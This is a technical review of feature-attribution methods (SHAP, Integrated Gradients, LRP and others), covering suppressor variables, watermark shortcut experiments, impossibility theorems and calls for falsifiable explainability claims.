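A shortcut must be in the data before a network can learn it, so researchers can also look for it there. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each detect one kind of image property. If such a detector can tell COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays better than chance, that property could serve as a shortcut. The study found differences in sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

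Attribution maps are poor at revealing signals like sharpness, so this test covers one of their main gaps. But it only finds properties for which someone has built a detector, and it doesn't show whether a particular network uses them. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) takes a broader approach. Its software, AutoQC, computes statistics for a whole collection of X-rays and flags images for a person to review before anyone trains a model on them.

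## Importance scores on features that say nothing about the label

People read a high score on a feature, such as the side marker on a chest X-ray, as support for three different claims:

- The model uses the feature, so its output would change if the feature did.
- The feature predicts the label, so the disease is more common among X-rays with one marker than among X-rays with another.
- The feature causes the label, so changing it would change whether the patient is ill.

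The first two claims are true of a shortcut, because the model uses the marker and the marker predicts the label in the training data. The third claim matters to people who want to intervene. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that treating a symptom may change a model's output without curing the disease.

Attribution methods address only the first claim, which can be true when the other two are false.

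### A model that has to use an uninformative feature

Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can diagnose the disease better by adjusting each reading for the patient's age. Age is a suppressor variable, which means it carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

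The simplest version has two features:

$$a = s + n, \qquad b = n, \qquad \text{label} = s$$

The signal $s$ is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the two groups are equally common. The noise $n$ is independent of the signal and normally distributed, with mean 0 and, say, standard deviation 3. The sign of $a$ alone gives the right diagnosis 63% of the time, and $b$ alone is no better than guessing. But $f = a - b$ is always right, because the noise cancels.

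Take an ill patient with $n = 3$, so that $a = 4$, $b = 3$ and the output is 1:

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −3 |
| Interventional SHAP | 4 | −3 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Every method gives $b$ a score. Conditional SHAP can credit a feature the model ignores if it is a copy of one the model uses, but here it credits $b$ because $b$ is useful once $a$ is known. Given only $a = 4$, the expected output is 0.42, since noise could explain the high reading. Adding $b$ removes that doubt and raises the expected output to 1, a gain of 0.58. If $b$ comes first, it adds nothing, so its score, the average over the two orders, is 0.29.

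Even the claim that the model uses $b$ has two meanings. If someone changes only $b$ in the patient's record, from 3 to 0, the output rises from 1 to 4. If the noise itself drops from 3 to 0, both features change and the output stays at 1. Haufe and colleagues use examples like this one to question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

### Which methods credit suppressors

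Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a more general case, in which $b$ shares only part of the noise in $a$. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_b}{w_a} = -c \, \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_b}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of that noise. With $c = 0.8$ and three times as much noise in $a$ as in $b$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's. Looking only at the top-ranked feature would therefore make the error worse.

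Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise is correlated. (The published formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which is wrong for a linear model. The correct score, the weight times the distance from the baseline, is also non-zero unless $b$ equals its baseline.) Counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes that would flip a decision, also change the suppressor.

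A few methods give a feature unrelated to the label a score of exactly zero, and they all use statistics of the data. For example, the linear activation pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, this covariance is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

Wilming and colleagues also show that methods do well on deletion tests when they assign importance to suppressors. These tests delete the highest-scoring features and measure the loss in accuracy. Removing $b$ from the example cuts accuracy from 100% to 63%, so a high score on $b$ would count as faithful.

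An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021), measured how often this happens on images. It used 100 datasets at each of several signal strengths, with 1,000 images per dataset. Each image was 8 by 8 pixels, with the signal in the lower left corner, a distractor unrelated to the label in the upper right, and both in the upper left. Linear classifiers learned to tell the two classes apart, almost perfectly when the signal was strong.

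The benchmark measured how well the absolute scores separated signal pixels from the rest, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random signal pixel scores higher than a random other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP, LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well. The activation pattern and its neural-network versions, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to 1. LRP and the shuffling methods gave the distractor's corner much more importance than the corner with only the signal.

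The pattern methods succeed partly because the benchmark defines importance as a statistical relation to the label, which is what they estimate. Their maps for a single image looked almost the same as their average map and barely resembled the image, so they reveal little about an individual prediction. Wilming and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to nonlinear problems and that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a pattern method for nonlinear models, and Haufe and colleagues report that such extensions have improved results on nonlinear benchmarks.

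### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked what drives the scores in ordinary photographs: information about the label, suppression, novelty, or simply how much a feature stands out. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and laid a bright, translucent watermark over some of them. They trained the same type of convolutional network under three conditions:

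- shortcut: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark;
- balanced: half of each class had it;
- clean: no photograph had it.

They trained 25 networks per condition, from five random starting points on each of five splits of the data, and tested all of them on all three kinds of photographs. The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat as "dog":

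| Training | Tested on shortcut data | Tested on balanced data | Tested on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The shortcut networks' performance dropped when the watermark no longer predicted the label (first row), which confirms that they relied on it. If attribution scores reflected this reliance, they should be much higher on the watermark for these networks than for the balanced ones.

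Clark and colleagues calculated the ratio of the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels to the average over the whole image. They compared each photograph with and without the watermark. The next table gives the average ratio for cats with the watermark. Its last two columns show how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains among the shortcut and balanced networks, over cats and dogs together.

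| Method | Shortcut | Balanced | Clean | Explained by whether the image has a watermark | Explained by shortcut or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 68% | 2% |
| ε-LRP | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 70% | 3% |
| LRP with α and β | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 67% | 3% |
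| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 39% | 0% |

Without the watermark, the same area had a ratio close to 1 for every method and condition. All five methods highlighted the area when the watermark was present, whether or not it had predicted the label in training. The edge detector, which uses no network, had a ratio in the same range. Moving the watermark to random positions gave similar results.

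The highest ratios came from the clean networks, which were trained on images without watermarks. When Clark and colleagues included these networks, the training condition explained 8% to 31% of the variation, and the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67%. They conclude that visual salience mainly drives the scores, but concede that novelty and information about the label also contribute.

The figures of 2 and 3% slightly understate the effect of the shortcut because they include images without a watermark, where the training made almost no difference. Adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised the ratio for LRP with α and β by 1.10 on the shortcut networks and by 0.79 on the balanced ones. For Integrated Gradients, the increases were 0.78 and 0.69. So the shortcut does have a small effect on the maps, as Cardozo and colleagues also found.

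### Bright pixels and inverted colours

A second experiment inverted the pixel values of the same photographs, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The networks performed about as well as before, and the shortcut networks still relied on the watermark. But for Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio under all three conditions. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the shortcut and balanced networks. DeconvNet and LRP with α and β still highlighted the watermark.

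This split fits how the methods work. The three that reversed multiply by the input or its distance from a baseline of zero, so bright pixels get a large factor in the usual encoding and a small one in the inverted encoding. The other two change the backward pass in ways that tend to highlight edges, and inversion preserves edges.

Clark and colleagues also tested lightness, a property of the whole image. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. The networks' AUROC was 0.97 on such data but 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class, so they relied heavily on lightness. Every method except DeconvNet gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whatever the training condition. Reliance on the shortcut can't explain this difference, because dark images were as informative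 as bright ones for the networks that used it. Only DeconvNet gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright images when lightness predicted the class, and its scores hardly changed otherwise.

The evidence is strong for these five methods on a standard convolutional network, but the paper's full title extends the conclusion to machine learning explanations in general. The comparison did not include gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or LIME. The ratio also ignores the signs of the scores, although a shortcut should push the output specifically towards "dog". Signed scores might separate the shortcut networks from the balanced ones more clearly.

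### When a score on a suppressor is correct

Most of these scores are defensible as descriptions of the model. In $f = a - b$, the weight of $b$ is −1. A developer who wants to remove unused columns needs to know this, because a method that gave $b$ a score of zero would lead her to delete it and lose 37 percentage points of accuracy.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) presents the choice between the two versions of SHAP as one between describing the model and describing the data. Both versions give $b$ a score, so neither solves the problem of suppressors. Someone who wants to know whether $b$ predicts the label by itself can test that on the data without an attribution method.

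The watermark scores can be defended in a similar way. The clean networks did worse on watermarked photographs, so the watermark affected their output and a high score may be accurate. Inverting the colours while keeping the baseline at zero changes the reference image from black to white, so Integrated Gradients measures each pixel's contribution relative to a different image.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging, but object that $a$ and $b$ can't vary independently in real data. Changing $b$ alone therefore shows little about how the model behaves in normal use. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relation to the label. This requirement is too strict when features matter only in combination. If the label is whether two coins landed the same way up, neither coin alone predicts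 the label, but a model needs both. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that image classes can also differ only in how features depend on each other.

A score on a suppressor correctly describes what the model computes, but it is wrong to read it as a description of the data. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another feature. In the second case, an auditor who treats the score as proof of discrimination could force the company to remove the correction.

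### How to check a highlighted watermark

A user who sees a highlighted watermark can't tell from the map whether it is a shortcut, a suppressor, something new to the network or just a bright shape. Adebayo and colleagues tried to measure this false alarm with SSIM. The 2019 discovery of the tag on horse photographs holds up because Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the images and saw the predictions change.

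The user can do the same in three steps:

1. Count how often the watermark appears in each class of the training data. If it is equally common in all of them, it can't be a shortcut by itself.
2. Compare the network's outputs for the same photographs with and without the watermark. A shortcut should push photographs of both classes towards the class it goes with.
3. Measure performance on photographs where the watermark follows the training pattern, where it is equally common in each class, and where it is absent.

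The third step distinguishes a shortcut from a disturbance. The shortcut networks scored higher on photographs with the usual pattern of watermarks than on clean ones (0.92 against 0.86), because the watermark indicated the label. The clean networks scored lower on the watermarked photographs (0.85 against 0.90), because the watermark only interfered with their predictions. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on all three kinds of photographs, so they needed no repair.

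The edit should restore what was under the watermark, or add the watermark to photographs that never had one. Covering the watermark with a black patch hides part of the animal, creates a new shape, and removes pixels that the network may need to correct for the watermark. The patch could therefore change the output and lower accuracy even if there is no shortcut. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that uses the watermark only for suppression could reduce its performance unnecessarily.

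## What can be proved about SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Every test described so far used particular networks and datasets, so a method that failed might do better elsewhere. A proof can cover a whole class of models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores are not guaranteed to give any information about how the output responds when a feature changes slightly.

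### The same score for opposite behaviour

Take a model with a single feature $t$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so every complete method gives the same score. Compare three models:

- $f(t) = t$ rises steadily.
- $g$ rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 at $t = 0.8$, then falls to 1 at $t = 1$ and keeps falling.
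- $h$ falls from 1 to 0.5 at $t = 0.5$, then rises to 1 at $t = 1$ and keeps rising.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| $g$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| $h$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Suppose $t$ is an applicant's savings and the output is a lender's rating of her. As in Kumar and colleagues' example, a positive score is unreliable advice, because saving more would raise her rating under $f$ but lower it under $g$. Under $h$, she might conclude from a score of 0 that her savings don't matter, although saving more would help her.

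The scores correctly compare her with an applicant who has no savings, but researchers also use such scores to predict how a model behaves near the input. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues. Liu's team took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

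### Extending the example to many features

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Here, "linear" describes the method, not the model. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear and complete, although Integrated Gradients is complete only if the model is smooth enough along the path from the baseline.

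For a model $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, the two properties together fix every score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

where the average runs over the baseline, which may be one input or a whole dataset. How the model behaves near the input determines the first term. The second also depends on how it behaves further away, and bending $f_j$ there can make the average as large or small as one likes. So for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model with both.

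Two conditions must hold:

- The feature takes continuous values, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. For SHAP, one training example outside it is enough. For Integrated Gradients, a black image usually lies far enough away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in the specified way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs meet this condition, because a large enough one can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

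Linear models don't meet the second condition because their slopes can't change from one input to another. For these models, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives that feature's slope everywhere.

### The theorem as a test that users can't pass

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of attribution scores as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and a rule for choosing between them based on the scores. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Each is measured on the model for which her rule does worst.

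For any complete and linear method and any rule, the theorem gives

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

This is because two models with opposite behaviour can have identical scores, so the rule must give the same answer with the same probability for both. If it answers "rises" with 70% probability, it is right 70% of the time about $f$ and 30% of the time about $g$. These accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if the user flipped a weighted coin instead.

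The result applies to two common uses of attribution maps. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better decision. The other is identifying spurious signals, which requires knowing whether changing a feature, such as the pixels of a watermark, changes the output at all.

The theorem's two requirements are compatible, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. Later papers sometimes wrongly restate the theorem as a conflict between axioms. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorem doesn't show that methods must disagree either. In the models constructed in the proof, all complete and linear methods give the feature in question the same score, and that score misleads the user.

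### Limits of the theorem

"No better than random guessing" describes the worst case. The theorem proves that the class contains misleading models, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. A user who knows that her network is nearly linear around the input can rule out a model like $g$.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case with very simple models. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at the input $x = 1$, where $a$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. For $a = 1$, the score is −0.6, although the output is rising. The signs differ whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for 30% of these models. In the general result, the share is between 25% and 50% for a family of such curves. A different distribution of $a$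 would give a different share. These models are far simpler than a neural network, so complexity isn't the only source of the problem.

The theorem also assumes that the user sees the scores for only one input with one baseline. Moving the baseline in the first example from 0 to 0.9 gives $f$ a score of 0.1 and $g$ a score of −0.5, so the user can tell them apart. A baseline this close to the input lies inside the neighbourhood she is asking about, so the first condition fails.

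The proof covers only interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to future work.

Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME fall outside the theorem because they are not complete. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. Bilodeau and colleagues describe this as a task on which gradient saliency always succeeds and SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not. Their formal statement is too strong because it claims that one neighbourhood size works for every model in the class. A network can be flat at the input and steep just beyond it, so the safe size depends on the model. The gradient can therefore mislead a user about any change of a fixed size, as one would expect from Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch result.

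### Recourse and spurious features on real data

To see whether trained networks are as misleading as the theorem allows, Bilodeau and colleagues used eight datasets. Five were tables, covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone (a sea snail). The other three were image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The procedure for each dataset was:

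1. Train ten networks from different random seeds and pick 20 test examples.
2. For each feature of an example, make 20 copies that differ only in that feature, spread over 10% of its range in either direction.
3. Run the network on the copies to find the true answer. For recourse, this is whether the output is higher on average when the feature goes up or when it goes down. For spurious features, it is whether the output varies more than it does for 80% of comparable changes.
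4. Predict the answer from the attribution score. For recourse, a score above a threshold means "raise the feature". For spurious features, an absolute score above a threshold means "the output is sensitive".
5. Repeat with 40 thresholds and plot sensitivity against the rate of false alarms.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did so on images.

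The recourse results are weaker support for the theorem than they seem, because the prediction rule can fail even on a linear model. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2, a value of −1 and a baseline of 0. Its score is −2, so the rule predicts that lowering the feature will raise the output, when it will in fact reduce the output. The researchers centred the tabular features on their averages, so many values were below zero. If half the values are below zero, the rule is right only about half the time on a linear model, whether the scores come from SHAP or from Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

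Using each feature's minimum as the baseline avoids this problem, because no value in the data is below it. Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline, but its results were often still close to guessing. A fairer test would divide each score by the difference between the feature's value and the baseline before reading its sign. The simple rule is still worth testing, since Bilodeau and colleagues took it from published studies that used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust.

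The image experiments tested one pixel at a time, so their poor results don't show that attribution maps are useless for finding larger objects. A user who suspects a watermark wants to know about hundreds of pixels together, and some methods did reveal visible patches in the tests with planted signals.

### Querying the model directly

The researchers found the true answers by changing a feature and running the network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then do the same. They also calculated how many runs this takes.

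Let $\delta$ be the largest change in the feature that the user cares about and $\varepsilon$ the smallest change in output that counts. The user also needs a limit $L$ on how steep the model can be. She runs the model on $n$ random values of the feature within $\delta$ of the original and concludes that the model depends on the feature if the output ever changes. She never raises a false alarm, and according to the theorem, her sensitivity is

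$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%.

If $p$ features can change together, the fraction becomes $(2\varepsilon / L\delta)^p$, which shrinks quickly as $p$ grows. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues report that roughly 20,000 runs give a sensitivity of over 90%, but their formula gives 88% for 20,000 runs and reaches 90% at about 22,000.

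The formula also underestimates the number of runs needed in some cases, because the proof assumes that the largest change in output occurs well inside the range of values. Suppose the output changes only when all ten pixels are close to their upper limits. The part of each pixel's range that produces the change is then half as wide, so a random run is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times less likely to land in it for all ten pixels, and 90% sensitivity takes about 22 million runs.

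Evenly spaced values work better here than random ones. With three values per pixel, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, every combination lies within 0.0084 of a tested one. The output can't drop by more than 0.0084 over that distance, so testing these combinations always reveals a change of 0.01. This takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ runs for ten pixels and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no strategy can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

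These numbers are large because the question covers every possible combination of changes. A narrower question takes far fewer runs. Two runs are enough to find out whether removing a particular watermark changes the prediction for a photograph, or how another $1,000 in savings would change an applicant's rating.

Direct querying works only if the user knows which change to test. The engineer who doesn't know about the hospital tag could try three values for each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, changing one number at a time, but this would take about 450,000 runs and could still miss a tag that affects the output only as a whole.

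*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains another impossibility result, showing that scoring features one by one can't represent certain very simple functions in which a single group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but overlooks their proposal to query the model.

### Features that can't change the prediction

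In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They argue that even exact Shapley values can rank features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. If so, approximating the values more accurately would not fix the problem.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), a shorter paper by the same two researchers, gives a worked example. In it, a set of features guarantees a prediction if keeping their values fixed keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

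Their model has four features that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the values of features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee an output of 0, and changing any one of them would change the output to 1. Feature 1 is irrelevant by their definition, because when the other three are 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 1.

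If all 16 combinations are equally likely, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.17 and each of the others has a value of −0.12. Feature 1 therefore has the largest absolute score, even though it is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 functions of four such features that don't always give the same output. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,544 predictions:

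| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

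Their paper emphasises the percentages of functions, which count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs has the problem. The percentages of predictions are more relevant to someone who wants one decision explained. Neither column measures how often the problem arises in trained models, since few of them resemble a random function of four yes-or-no features.

One could defend the Shapley values by arguing that their signs resolve the conflict. In the example, feature 1 has a positive score, which counts towards an output of 1, while the prediction is 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that feature 1 plays no part in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. They also note that both features' scores sometimes have the same sign, although this happens in only about 1% of predictions.

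A better defence is that the two approaches measure different things. The model's average output is 3/16 over all combinations but 3/8 over those where feature 1 is 0, because the model can output 1 only when feature 1 is 0. The positive score reflects this increase. Relevance does not, because it depends only on what guarantees the prediction for this input. An engineer who removed feature 1 as irrelevant would break the model for other inputs, such as (1, 1, 0, 0). But a person who wants to change this decision should ignore feature 1 and look at the other three.

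Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed", but their diagnosis is only that some sets of features should not count when the method assigns importance. This is an objection to the usual value function, not to Shapley's formula. If $v(S)$ is instead 1 when the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, the formula gives features 2, 3 and 4 a score of 1/3 each and feature 1 a score of 0.

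Such a value function also has drawbacks. A guarantee must hold for every combination of values, including ones that never occur, and the function is hard to compute. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge the heavy computation required by logical reasoning as a weakness of their approach, and Huang and Marques-Silva think efficient algorithms for rigorous scores are unlikely even for some restricted classes of model.

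### Making an explanation testable

A method can satisfy its axioms and still fail at the task that people use it for. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before it defined what they were for. They ask researchers to make falsifiable claims, for which some experiment could show that the claim is wrong. Their checklist for papers has five points:

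- a precise definition of what the explanation is supposed to achieve, and for whom;
- claims that an experiment could refute, instead of axioms without evidence;
- a test of faithfulness that matches the stated goal, instead of pictures that look convincing;
- a concrete use, instead of a vague promise such as "helps trust";
- an evaluation with the intended users in the intended setting.

Explanations that give the smallest change needed to alter a prediction meet the first point, because anyone can make the change and rerun the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the randomization tests of 2018 as a good example of the second. They add that no single test covers every aspect of faithfulness, so a method may pass one test and fail another.

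Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence: a proof that the method has a property, an automatic measurement on real models, and a study of whether people do a task better with the explanation. Researchers usually treat these separately. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to check whether an automatic measurement predicts success at a particular task before relying on it. The experiments on recourse by Bilodeau and colleagues partly do this, because they compare scores with the answers a user needs, but no people took part.

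To find out how common the problem is, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explanation from three large machine-learning conferences. It classed 77% of the papers as proposing a new method, but only 11% as giving a formal definition of the goal and 11% as including a user study. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate.

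They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of whom (71%) had used feature attribution. More of them had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented (53%) than because it had rigorous research behind it (29%). Asked about difficulties, 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Still, 76% had found the methods at least moderately helpful. As Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

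One objection to their position is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, which was whether predictions improved. Explanation methods lack such a measure, so it is harder to tell whether a new one is better than the last. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't ask researchers to stop developing methods, and they criticize methods that claim to help particular users, not basic research into how networks work.
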